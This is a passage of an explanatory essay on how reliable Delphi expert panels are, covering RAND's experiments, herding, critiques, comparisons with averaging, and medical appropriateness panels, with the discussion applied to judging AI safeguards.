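# How reliable are Delphi-style expert panels for judging AI safeguards?

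## What a Delphi panel is and how its reliability can be tested

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions in two or more anonymous rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, devised the method around 1950 to forecast military technology and named it after the Greek oracle. Medical researchers have used it most since the 1980s. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* counted 19,831 articles, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals. More recently, researchers have used Delphi panels for AI policy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, and other groups have asked experts which safeguards (technical or organisational measures meant to reduce a risk from AI) would help most.

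According to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), the Delphi method rests on the premise that experts who answer repeatedly and see one another's answers will move towards consensus, and that this consensus can serve as a form of evidence. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* (Niederberger and Spranger, 2020) reports that a US health research agency ranked Delphi studies lowest for questions of cause and effect, below correlation studies. This is compatible with the premise, since the ranking still counts them as evidence. An official drafting rules for AI companies might read that most experts on a panel agree that a certain safeguard works. To judge how much that should count, she needs to know how the organisers ran the panel, what they asked, and whether anybody could ever find out that the answer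 was wrong.

### The procedure

The four features of a Delphi are anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explained them as remedies for the faults of committees. In a meeting, the person who talks most has the most influence, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Anonymity removes that advantage and lets people change their minds without losing face.

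Between rounds, panellists receive feedback, which usually includes the median (the middle answer) and some measure of the spread, and sometimes written reasons. Dalkey wanted this feedback controlled because much of what people say in a discussion serves their own interests rather than the problem. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) describes researchers collecting the reasons behind the extreme answers and condensing them so that each gets equal weight. This lets the researchers decide which arguments the panel will read, and readers of the study often cannot check how they did it. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 Delphi studies and found that 62% did not report how the organisers had analysed the open-ended answers.

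Delphi panels usually run two or three rounds. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that further rounds can produce "forced consensus", in which dissenters change their answers to be done with the exercise. Other panelists drop out, and losing half the panel is not rare. If those who leave are mostly dissenters, measured agreement rises even though nobody has changed their mind.

Organisers calculate the group's answer from the last round of responses, typically by taking the median, so nobody has to sign a joint statement and panellists can still disagree at the end. Dalkey saw this as protection against pressure to conform. Many later organisers have instead made agreement the goal and set a consensus threshold, a rule for declaring that the panel has agreed.

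For example, the organisers of a hypothetical panel ask five experts by what percentage mandatory outside testing before release would reduce the number of serious AI incidents over the next five years.

| Panellist | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | 10% | 20% |
| Lawyer | 20% | 25% |
| Economist | 30% | 30% |
| Machine-learning researcher | 60% | 40% |
| Auditor | 80% | 50% |
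| **Median** | **30%** | **30%** |

After the first round, everyone receives the median, the range of the middle half of the answers (20% to 60%), and two unsigned comments. The engineer wrote that most incidents come from what customers do with a system after release, which no earlier test can catch. The auditor wrote that outside testers find faults that in-house teams miss. In the second round, the gap between the lowest and highest answers shrinks from 70 percentage points to 30.

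Suppose the organisers define consensus as four of the five answers lying within ten points of the median. Only two answers are that close in round one, but four are in round two, so the organisers can truthfully report a consensus even though the median estimate has not changed.

The auditor may have come down by 30 points because the engineer made a good argument that she had not considered, which is how the method is meant to work. Or she may have seen how far she was from the group's answer and moved towards it just because it was the group's answer, without new evidence or argument. This is called herding. The figures in the table would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the organisers would need her reasons for the change, or a comparison panel that saw the comments without the median.

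### What a Delphi is not

Delphi is a type of structured expert elicitation, which is any planned procedure for getting numerical judgments from experts and combining them. Another type is the IDEA protocol, in which experts make a private estimate, talk, and then make a second private estimate. These procedures support different conclusions, though newspapers and policy papers tend to report them all as "experts say".

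A one-round survey gives respondents no feedback, so they can neither herd nor learn from one another during it. A survey of a large random sample can also describe a whole profession, which a Delphi cannot do because its organisers choose panellists for what they know. Gordon warns that a panel's results predict neither the views of a larger population nor those of a different Delphi panel. "80% of experts agree" should therefore read "80% of these experts agree". A survey of hand-picked experts has the same limit, and it also lacks a Delphi's second round.

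The distinction between a Delphi and a face-to-face committee has blurred. In the best-known medical version, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, between 9 and 18 experts receive a review of the evidence, rate treatments privately, meet for a day or two to discuss the ones they disagree on, and then rate again. The meeting can expose a misunderstanding that a questionnaire would miss, but it gives up anonymity and allows a dominant talker to influence the others. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, 43% of the studies were self-described "modified" Delphis, a label that covers many different changes. Another variant, the real-time Delphi, has no rounds. Panellists log in whenever they like, see the group's current answer and revise their own, so two people on the same panel may react to quite different feedback.

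In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Participants may discuss and revise their forecasts, as they would in a Delphi. A tournament differs from a Delphi in its scoring, which shows who was right. An ordinary Delphi ends when the panel's answers settle or the planned rounds run out, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to check the answers later.

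The policy Delphi has a different purpose. Murray Turoff, who introduced it in 1969, described it in Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975) as a way to draw out "the strongest possible opposing views" on an issue. He defined a policy issue as "one for which there are no experts, only informed advocates and referees". The organisers choose people who will disagree, collect the options, have the panel rate them for such things as desirability and feasibility, and then look for the assumptions behind their disagreements. A sponsor may ask for a design that makes consensus unlikely. Turoff thought it was hard to tell whether two panellists disagree because the facts are uncertain or because their interests differ. The invented auditor's firm, for example, might sell the tests. A policy Delphi would try to find out why she said 80% instead of averaging her estimate with the others, as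 a conventional Delphi would.

### Agreement, reproducibility and accuracy

A "reliable" expert panel can mean at least three things. Agreement is how close the panellists' answers are to one another. Reproducibility is how closely a second panel given the same task matches the first panel's answer. Accuracy is how close the panel's answer is to an independently determined outcome.

Dalkey thought reproducibility should matter to analysts as repeating an experiment matters to scientists. Another analyst using the same approach with different experts should get similar results. He expected groups to be more reproducible than individuals if organisers drew the groups at random from the pool of experts, but added that in practice they probably never do. Khodyakov and colleagues list low replicability among the standing criticisms of the Delphi method, along with sensitivity to who sits on the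 panel and how they were chosen.

Experts on a panel can agree with each other, and with a second panel, and still be wrong. Imagine five experts who estimate what share of attempts to misuse an AI system a new filter would block. They answer 85, 88, 90, 90 and 92%. A second panel of five answers 86, 89, 90, 91 and 93%. Both medians are 90%, and by any ordinary rule both panels have reached consensus. In a later test with attackers who adapt their methods, the filter blocks only 40%. All ten experts had relied on the same test by the filter's manufacturer, in which the attackers never adapted, so their estimates amounted to one piece of evidence.

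A little algebra shows why repeating the exercise did not help. Write each expert's answer as *T* + *b* + *e*, where *T* is the truth, *b* is an error that all the experts share, and *e* is a personal error that averages zero, has variance *σ*² and is independent from one expert to the next. If a panel of *n* experts reports its mean, the expected squared error is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

A larger panel shrinks only the second term. Subtracting one panel's mean from another's cancels both *T* and *b*, leaving only personal errors. Two panels from the same pool can therefore match almost perfectly whether *b* is zero or about 50 percentage points, as it is with the filter.

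A second panel from a different pool is a harder test. If its shared error is *c*, the difference between the panels includes *b* − *c*, and a large gap means at least one panel is far from the correct answer. A small gap is reassuring only to the extent that the two pools got their beliefs from different sources. Security staff at AI companies and academics who have read those companies' papers may share many of the same sources.

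Dalkey knew that pooling could go wrong in this way. He pointed out that several people have, by definition, at least as much information as one of them, and also at least as much misinformation. The median is mathematically guaranteed only to be at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. With the filter, the median met that standard but was still 50 points from the truth.

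### Three kinds of question

Whether a panel's accuracy can be tested depends largely on what the organisers asked. Some questions are about facts that will become known, such as whether any AI company will report the theft of a model before the end of 2028. Once 2028 is over, anyone can look up the answer and score the panel. Other questions are about the causal effect of a measure, such as whether compulsory outside testing would reduce serious incidents, and by how much. Others are value judgments, such as whether that reduction would be worth a six-month delay to every new system.

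Gordon similarly divides questions into those about forecasts, desirability and the means to an end, and observes that they may need different experts. Close knowledge of current research helps with a forecast, but it gives nobody special authority over how to trade safety against delay. Dalkey reported the prevailing view of the time that value judgments cannot be accurate in any clear sense. He proposed checking them indirectly, by testing whether the answers avoid arbitrary scatter, whether they converge after feedback, and whether similar groups reach similar judgments. These checks measure agreement and reproducibility, so a panel whose members share a prejudice would pass all of them.

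Questionnaires often combine different kinds of judgment in a single score. In Gordon's own example, a panel scores ways of preventing nuclear proliferation from 1 to 10, where 10 means "most effective and practical". A very effective measure that no government would accept might get a 5, and so might a weak measure that is easy to adopt. A reader who sees only the 5 cannot tell how effective the panel thought the measure was. AI questionnaires that use a single "priority" score have the same problem.

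The claim that a safeguard works is causal. It compares the harm that occurs with the safeguard to the harm that would have occurred without it, and only one of these can be observed. Suppose a government makes outside testing compulsory and incidents fall by 30%, as the invented panel estimated. The panel may have been right, but incidents may also have fallen because companies were growing more careful anyway, or because customers had learned to avoid the riskiest products.

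Safeguards against rare disasters are even harder to judge by their results. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%. A safeguard that halves the yearly risk raises that to about 95%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the official would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the safeguard had worked.

Medicine can use randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that a difference in outcomes can be credited to the condition. Some AI safeguards can be tested in close to the same way. A laboratory can launch a thousand attacks on a system with a filter and a thousand on the same system without one, and the comparison is sound for that filter and those attacks. Nobody can do this for a licensing law or a company's safety culture, at least not on the scale that matters, and the AI systems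 would have changed by the time a natural comparison produced results.

Khodyakov and colleagues recommend Delphi for forward-looking topics on which expert opinion is the only source of evidence, and advise against it where the evidence is already strong. This is sensible, but it steers panels towards the questions on which their accuracy is hardest to check. The official can still ask what information the panellists had. Niederberger and Spranger quote the psychologist Anthony Jorm as saying that the quality of a Delphi's evidence depends on the inputs available to the experts as well as on the method of finding consensus. The invented panel on outside testing had two opinions to consider, one from the engineer and one from the auditor. If the organisers had also sent round a log of past incidents, marked to show which ones a test before release would have caught, the auditor's move from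 80% to 50% would be much easier to interpret.

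## The RAND experiments and later tests of what a second round does

To tell whether panelists who revise their answers are learning or just following the group, researchers need questions with known answers, or a comparison group that rethinks its answers without seeing anyone else's. RAND's first Delphi study had neither. In 1951 the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to do the United States irreparable damage. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, a short history of RAND. After several more questionnaires the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360.

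The report stayed secret for about ten years before Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published an account of it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest at the start and just over twice the lowest at the end. But nobody ever found out the right number, so the study cannot show whether the final range was any closer to it than the first guesses were. Dalkey (1967) conceded in *Delphi* that with questions of this sort "all we can say is that opinions do converge". He valued the bombing study for a by-product: the experts' reasons had contained the outline of a model of strategic bombing, which analysts later worked out in detail.

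### Experiments with known answers

Dalkey thought three things could make a panel's answers converge: social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information from the feedback. RAND researchers tried to separate these in a 1964 experiment, which he describes in the same paper, using 20 questions whose answers could be found in an almanac. Twenty-three people answered, saw a summary of the group's answers, and answered again. Another eleven were asked to reassess without any feedback or even a reminder of their own first answers. On 18 of the 20 questions the two groups converged by a comparable amount, and the group without feedback was as accurate as the group with it.

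The control group had only eleven people, but the result casts doubt on the idea that panelists converge because they exchange views. Feedback did have some effect. In the group that received it, the middle half of the second-round answers fell within the range of the middle half of the first-round answers on every question, compared with 13 of 20 questions in the group that reconsidered without feedback.

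RAND ran a much larger series in 1968, and Dalkey's 1969 report gives the results. The subjects were paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30. They estimated how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, how many suicides the United States had recorded in 1967, or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. Dalkey wanted questions that the students couldn't answer from memory but knew enough to guess at, and whose answers he could look up. Between rounds the students saw the median and the quartiles (the values that mark off the middle half of the answers) but were given no new facts.

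Answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured error as a ratio: a median double the true figure and a median half of it are equally wrong. In the second round, 89 of 220 medians became more accurate, 51 became less accurate, and 80 stayed the same, so 64% of those that changed improved. Dalkey calculated that chance alone would produce a result this lopsided less than 1% of the time. In each of the eleven groups, at least as many medians improved as worsened.

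So the second round helped modestly, but three in five medians did not improve, and Dalkey himself called the overall gain "not particularly impressive". The answers converged far more than they improved in accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose the true figure is 1,000 and five panellists guess at it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 25, 100, 250, 1,000, 2,500 | 100, 200, 300, 500, 600 |
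| Highest divided by lowest | 100 | 6 |
| Median | 250 | 300 |
| Median is too low by a factor of | 4 | 3.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the spread fell by 61% and the error by 13%. The fourth panellist started with the right answer and then halved it. The range of answers no longer includes the truth, as it did in the first round. Anyone who saw only the final answers would think the panel had largely ruled out a figure as high as 1,000.

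Dalkey found something like this in his own data. In the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so a group whose first answers lay close together was usually nearer the truth, although the correlation for single questions was only 0.26. On questions where the students rated themselves most competent, the median missed by about 15% on average when the first answers were tightly bunched, and by a factor of nearly five when they were widely scattered, though some of these averages rest on few questions. By the second round, the same amount of spread went with a larger error, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". In the invented example, the error similarly rises from 30% of the spread to 67%.

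Agreement in the first round of a Delphi study is some evidence of accuracy, because panellists have not yet seen the group's answer. It is stronger evidence than agreement in the last round, which the procedure has helped to produce, so an organiser who publishes only the final level of agreement leaves out the more useful figure.

The 1969 report also re-examined whether people improve simply by thinking again. Two groups of students reconsidered their answers without feedback. In the group that waited a day, nine medians improved and nine worsened; in the group that waited half an hour, four improved and seven worsened. In a comparison group that received the usual feedback, eight improved and five worsened. Dalkey concluded that feedback was clearly responsible for the improvement, contrary to the 1964 result, but that is weak evidence because each group answered only 20 questions. When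 the group that had waited a day received feedback in a third round, six medians improved and six worsened.

### Holdouts and swingers

If most of the movement is towards the median, it is not obvious why the median should improve. If every student had adopted it, they would have agreed perfectly and the median would not have changed.

Dalkey's explanation depends on who stays put. He called the people who kept their first answer "holdouts" and those who changed it "swingers". The holdouts were more accurate than the swingers in the first round, presumably because people who know something about telephones in Africa see less reason to change their guess. Let *H* be the average of the holdouts' answers and *S* the average of the swingers', both on a logarithmic scale, and let *h* be the share of the panel that holds out. The group's average is then

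*G* = *hH* + (1 − *h*)*S*.

If every swinger moves a fraction *a* of the way towards *G*, the group's average shifts by

*a* × *h* × (1 − *h*) × (*H* − *S*).

When some panelists (the "swingers") move their estimates toward the panel's average in the second round and the others (the "holdouts") keep theirs, the panel's average always shifts toward the holdouts' average. If half the panel holds out and each swinger moves halfway to the panel's first-round average, the panel's average shifts by one-eighth of the distance between the two groups' first-round averages, while the spread of the swingers' estimates halves. A second round can therefore increase agreement a lot while improving accuracy only a little.

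The swingers in this model move towards the middle only because it is the middle, without learning anything about telephones. This is herding, but the group's answer still improves because the holdouts happen to be closer to the truth. If the holdouts are the people who are most wrong, the same arithmetic moves the panel further from the truth.

The model leaves part of the improvement unexplained. Dalkey found that the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts alone on 94 questions in the first round and 125 in the second. Convergence by itself cannot produce that increase. He also found that, among students equally far from the median, those further from the true answer changed their estimates more, as if the feedback had prompted them to use partial knowledge. He described two forces acting on each student, a "pull of the median" and a much weaker "pull of the true".

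When a group's first median was already very accurate, the second round made it slightly worse on average. In an early experiment with four rounds, the answers were best in the second round and had worsened by the fourth. Dalkey could not say whether the participants had run out of information or were just tired, since they did each set of questions in a single afternoon. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that the spread of answers continues to fall with each round, so agreement may keep growing after accuracy has stopped improving.

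### Sackman's critique and the replies

By the early 1970s companies and governments had commissioned hundreds of Delphi studies, few of which resembled Dalkey's experiments. The commissioned studies had questions about the future, their panellists were whoever the organisers considered expert, and hardly anybody checked the answers. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974), also at RAND, compared about 150 studies with the standards for questionnaires and experiments set by the American Psychological Association and similar bodies. He recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it experimentally.

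Several of his charges concern sloppy work that a more careful organiser could avoid, such as vague questions and snap judgments on complicated issues. Others concern the method itself. He argued that the agreement was "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He reported considerable evidence that laypeople and experts often give indistinguishable answers, which would undermine the reason for convening experts. He also held that the accuracy of a Delphi is necessarily suspect until someone compares its answers with an independent outcome.

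Sackman claimed less for his evidence than his recommendation suggests. He had not surveyed all applications of Delphi, and wrote that he had "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results were unreliable and invalid. He also had not systematically compared Delphi with other ways of forecasting or planning. This is a serious gap, because an official who drops Delphi will probably turn to a committee or a favourite adviser, and Sackman had not shown that either would do better.

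In 1975, Joseph Coates objected in *In Defense of Delphi* that Sackman had judged Delphi as a scientific instrument, when it was meant to help people deliberate on questions the facts can't settle. Peter Goldschmidt, in *Scientific Inquiry or Political Critique?*, published the same year, agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but thought it a mistake to condemn the method for the way people had applied it. Both points are fair, but if a Delphi is an aid to deliberation, as Coates argued, its organisers should not present the result as a finding about what works.

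Neither reply addressed the complaint about outcomes, and the few people who later checked them were sometimes disappointed. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) revisited a 1969 Delphi forecast and contacted the original panellists again. The forecasts had proved too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. One disappointing forecast is weak evidence about Delphi in general, but this follow-up is the kind of test Sackman was asking for.

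### Delphi against a simple average

The natural alternative to a Delphi is to average the estimates of people who never interact. Averaging takes little effort and reduces the random error in individual estimates, as Yaniv (2012) notes, though not the error they share. A Delphi's first round already supplies this average, so the later rounds are worthwhile only if they improve on it.

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments that had compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured group procedures.

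A score of twelve to two is unlikely to be luck. If the two methods were equally good and the studies independent, one side or the other would win by at least that margin about once in 77 tries. Five to one is much less convincing, since a result at least that lopsided would come up by luck more than one time in five. Such a tally also counts a tiny improvement as a full win. Dalkey's results with students would count as a win for Delphi even though most of the medians did not improve. So the review supports the claim that a second round usually helps a little, but not any particular estimate of how much.

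The studies in the tally have problems of their own. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published alongside the review, notes that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions. If a study doesn't report what feedback the panellists saw, for example, it is hard to know what the method that did better actually was. Results from students answering almanac questions also may not carry over to professionals judging their own field. Dalkey shared this worry. He thought his findings also held for short-range economic forecasts, but wanted more controlled exercises to confirm it.

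In a later experiment, reported in *Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) found no significant overall difference in accuracy between Delphi, ordinary meetings, prediction markets (in which people bet on the answer) and nominal groups (in which people write down their estimates privately, discuss them, and estimate again). They put 227 people into 44 groups, eleven for each method, and gave them ten factual questions with percentages for answers. Delphi did as well as meetings on eight questions and better on two. Prediction markets did worse than meetings on three and better on none.

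No participant in that experiment held a piece of the answer that the others lacked, so the group had little to exchange and the choice of procedure could hardly matter much. A panel of AI engineers, lawyers and auditors is different, at least in principle, because each member knows things that the others don't, though a Delphi may not draw that knowledge out.

Dalkey's own results were mixed in the older comparisons with face-to-face discussion. In one experiment, ten graduate students answered some questions by questionnaire and others in structured discussion. The questionnaires gave the better answer on 13 of 20 questions, a difference well within the range of chance. In another, small groups discussed their answers after a round of Delphi feedback. The discussion improved nine medians and worsened eight, so it neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed accuracy.

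### Herding

Herding often starts as a reasonable response to feedback. Someone who has no idea how many telephones there are in Africa has good reason to move towards five million after learning that it is the median guess. Others may move because they are uncomfortable being the outlier or want to be finished, as in the "forced consensus" that Khodyakov and colleagues warn of. Anonymity protects panellists from one another's disapproval, but they can still see from the feedback how far they are from the rest of the group.

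The harm is mainly that outsiders then overestimate the panel's precision. If 25 panellists make independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the mean of their answers has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of 20 divided by the square root of 25, or 4 points. If they all then see the mean and move three-quarters of the way towards it, the mean and its true standard error do not change. But the standard deviation falls to 5 points, so an outsider who applied the usual formula to the final answers would get a standard error of 1 point, a quarter of the true figure, even if every panellist answered honestly.

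Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, showed this happening in a laboratory in Zurich. They asked 144 students to answer factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, five times each. Between attempts, some students saw nothing, some saw the average of the others' estimates, and some saw every estimate. The answers of those who saw the others' estimates converged, but the group's error did not improve. The truth tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers. The students also became more confident as they converged, although they had no better grounds for it.

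Six years later Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reported nearly the opposite. Their 1,360 participants made estimates online and then revised them twice. In some groups everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of those contacts' answers. Those groups' answers became both more similar and more accurate. In other groups one person sat at the centre of the network and everyone else saw that person's answer. Those groups' answers tended to move towards the central person's, and became more or less accurate depending on what that person had answered.

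The two results conflict less than they seem to. Answers converged in both studies, but the studies differ on whether the group's average became more accurate. In the equal networks, people whose first answers were more accurate revised them less, so the average moved toward their answers. Dalkey saw the same pattern in his holdouts nearly fifty years earlier. Social influence improves the average when the more accurate people revise less and nobody has outsized influence. If the more accurate people don't revise less, the answers still converge, but the average stays the same or gets worse.

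A Delphi that feeds back only a median resembles the equal network, since every panellist counts once. This removes the outsized influence, at least until the organisers start choosing whose comments to circulate. Whether the stubborn panellists are also the accurate ones depends on the subject. With almanac questions, someone who holds firm probably knows something. When the question is whether compulsory outside testing would prevent AI incidents, an expert may hold firm because of what she knows, because she has argued the same position in public for years, or because her employer sells the tests. The organisers cannot check which, because they have no true answer to compare with.

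Studies of Delphi-like procedures suggest that the majority strongly influences panellists. Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), in *Judgment Change During Delphi-Like Procedures*, and Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), who asked whether Delphi raises accuracy or "simply" induces consensus, both found that panellists tended to change their answers towards the majority view. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a variant in which people answered multiple-choice questions repeatedly and saw only a summary of the group's answers, with no names attached. The experimenters gave participants an incentive to reveal that they did not know the answer, but still found substantial social influence.

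The size of the majority may matter as well. In an experiment that Schifano and Niederberger describe, Barrios and colleagues found participants more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement than when it showed less. Below that level, there were signs that people deliberately answered against the emerging consensus. This is a concern for health research, where 81% of the Delphi studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review defined consensus as a percentage of panellists in agreement. If an item stands at 76% after the first round, telling the panel so may itself raise agreement safely above the threshold in the second.

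*Improving the Delphi process* (Bolger and Wright, 2011) points out that panellists can give too little weight to the views of others as well as too much, and suggests getting them more involved and motivated as a remedy. An organiser therefore can't fix a Delphi just by discouraging change. The aim is what *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) calls virtuous opinion change, in which only the panellists who are wrong change their answers.

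### Randomised tests of feedback

Medical researchers have since randomly assigned members of real Delphi panels to receive different kinds of feedback. Most of these panels were choosing core outcome sets, which are agreed lists of the results that every trial of a treatment should measure, such as survival or pain. Patients and health professionals rate each outcome for importance. Organisers must decide whether patients see only other patients' ratings in the second round, or the professionals' ratings too.

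Brookes and colleagues (2016) tested this choice in three randomised trials within real surveys. According to Schifano and Niederberger's summary, agreement between the groups increased when participants saw each group's ratings, compared with seeing only those of their peers. MacLennan and colleagues (2018) then compared three feedback strategies in a Delphi on prostate cancer and could not confirm the effect. A likely reason appears in their paper's title, which ends with "in a setting with high initial agreement". If patients and professionals start with the same priorities, showing them each other's ratings can't bring them much closer.

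The trials make it plausible that organisers can raise or lower agreement between groups by choosing what each group sees, if the groups disagree to begin with. They don't show whether the extra agreement is an improvement. A patient who raises her rating for nerve damage after seeing the surgeons' scores may have realised how serious it is, or she may have deferred to the surgeons. There is no correct list of outcomes to check her new rating against. The same problem would arise in a Delphi in which AI developers and civil-society groups rated safeguards for priority. If the two groups' ratings converged after each saw the other's, that would show that the feedback had an effect, but not which safeguards should have priority.

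Schifano and Niederberger also describe a randomised experiment on urban sustainability by Meijering and Tobi, in which experts who saw their own previous answer changed it less often, but the final level of consensus was no different. As of January 2025, Schifano and Niederberger knew of no study of how the number of rounds or the stopping rule affects the result, although every organiser has to decide on both.

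The other choice is whether to give panellists numbers or reasons as feedback. There is a good case for reasons, because a panellist can check an argument, whereas a median only shows her which way the group leans. Some practitioners prefer written feedback because it keeps panellists from siding with the majority too early. Bolger and Wright hold that panellists' detailed reasoning is the best available clue to the right answer. They recommend drawing it out deliberately and making sure that the panel evaluates all of it, including the unpopular parts.

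The experimental evidence for sharing reasons between rounds is weaker than the argument for it. In 1968, Dalkey tested whether sharing reasons improved accuracy. Students in one group had to explain any answer that fell outside the middle half of first-round answers, and everyone in the group saw a summary of the explanations before answering a third time. A control group went through the same rounds without seeing any reasons. The group that saw reasons did not improve more than the control group. More than fifty years later, Schifano and Niederberger still describe the effect of different forms of feedback as controversial.

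Dalkey's result may reflect his students' lack of knowledge more than the value of sharing reasons. None of them knew much about the questions, so their explanations were also guesses, and he remarked that "piling opinion on opinion" would soon bring diminishing returns. He did not test feedback that contained hard information, but he called this an important area for further work. On an AI safeguards panel, if only one panellist had seen the results of an attack on a filter, the organisers could send those results to the others. A fair test would give some panels the median, some the evidence, and some both, on questions whose answers the organisers could later check.

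## Medical panels that rated the same treatments

Medical researchers seldom have a known answer to check a panel's answer against, so they have instead tested reproducibility by giving several panels the same questions. In one case they drew the panels at random from a pool of experts, which Dalkey thought organisers probably never did. Most of this work uses the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, the modified Delphi in which panellists meet before rating a second time.

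The method began as an attempt to explain why, in the early 1980s, surgeons in some regions performed certain operations far more often than surgeons elsewhere. One hypothesis was that the extra operations were unnecessary. Shekelle (2008) recounts in *Appropriateness criteria* that investigators at RAND and UCLA hoped to learn from published studies which patients should have each operation. They reviewed the literature on six procedures and found that it did not cover most of the patients doctors see, so they turned to panels of doctors to fill the gaps.

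### How the method works

*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) calls a treatment appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing", regardless of cost.

The organisers first review the evidence, which takes at least six months of work if nobody has done it before. Where randomised trials are lacking, they include weaker studies. They send the review to every panellist. Meanwhile, clinicians and researchers draw up a list of scenarios, each describing a type of patient precisely enough for one rating to apply to everyone who fits the description. One scenario describes a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, disease in two coronary arteries, a low to moderate surgical risk and specified results on two heart tests. Lists have run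 from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

At home, panellists rate every scenario on a scale from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

The panel then meets for a day or two. Each panellist has a sheet showing her own ratings and the spread of everyone's ratings. The moderator concentrates on scenarios where the ratings diverge, and tries to find out whether the panellists disagree about the treatment or are picturing different patients. Panellists have to judge the treatment for an average patient of an average doctor in an average hospital. They can rewrite the scenarios and definitions, and after the discussion they rate everything again individually.

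A fixed rule turns the second ratings into a label. A median of 7 to 9 makes the treatment appropriate for that scenario, 4 to 6 makes it uncertain, and 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate. If the panellists disagree, the treatment is labelled uncertain whatever the median. On a panel of nine, disagreement usually means that at least three people rated the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rated it 7 to 9. Some studies add a round in which panellists judge whether appropriate treatments are also necessary, meaning that a doctor would be wrong not to offer them.

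Four invented scenarios show how the rule behaves.

| Scenario | Ratings by nine panellists | Median | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | Appropriate |
| B | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | Uncertain |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | Uncertain |
| D | 1, 2, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |

B and C get the same label, even though everyone in B thinks the benefits and harms roughly balance, while a third of the panel in C strongly opposes a treatment that the rest support. D differs from C only in that one opponent gave a 4 instead of a 3, but as a result the treatment is rated appropriate.

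Borderline cases like this occur in practice. A 1996 Spanish panel on heart surgery reconvened to look at 90 apparent inconsistencies among some 2,000 scenarios, such as a treatment that got a worse label for patients who seemed to need it more. In most of them, a small shift by one or two panellists would have changed the label. Fitch and colleagues also give an example in which half of a 12-member panel rates a treatment 1 to 3 and the other half rates it 6 to 8. The usual rule does not count this as disagreement, because only two of the higher ratings reach 7. Investigators in Madrid have devised an alternative rule, based on the spread of the ratings, that does.

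Fitch and colleagues object to calling this a consensus method because it aims to detect agreement, not to create it, but the meeting can still create agreement. *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness of spinal manipulation*, a study of panels on chronic back and neck pain, reports ratings of 450 scenarios before and after a meeting. The back-pain panel agreed on 18% of them when rating at home and 39% at the meeting. The average median moved only from 5.2 to 5.0, and the average distance of a rating from the median fell from 1.0 to 0.9. Agreement could double with such small changes because rules for agreement typically count how many panellists' ratings fall within the same third of the scale, and a one-point change can move a rating into a different third. The presentations at the meeting did not increase the number of scenarios the panel agreed on.

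### Three panels for each operation

*The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) reports the main test of whether a second panel would reach the same answers. It covered hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart by bypass surgery or by widening an artery. Medical specialty societies nominated experts for each procedure, and the researchers randomly drew three panels of nine from each list, keeping the mix of specialties the same. The three panels for each procedure rated identical scenarios without contact with one another.

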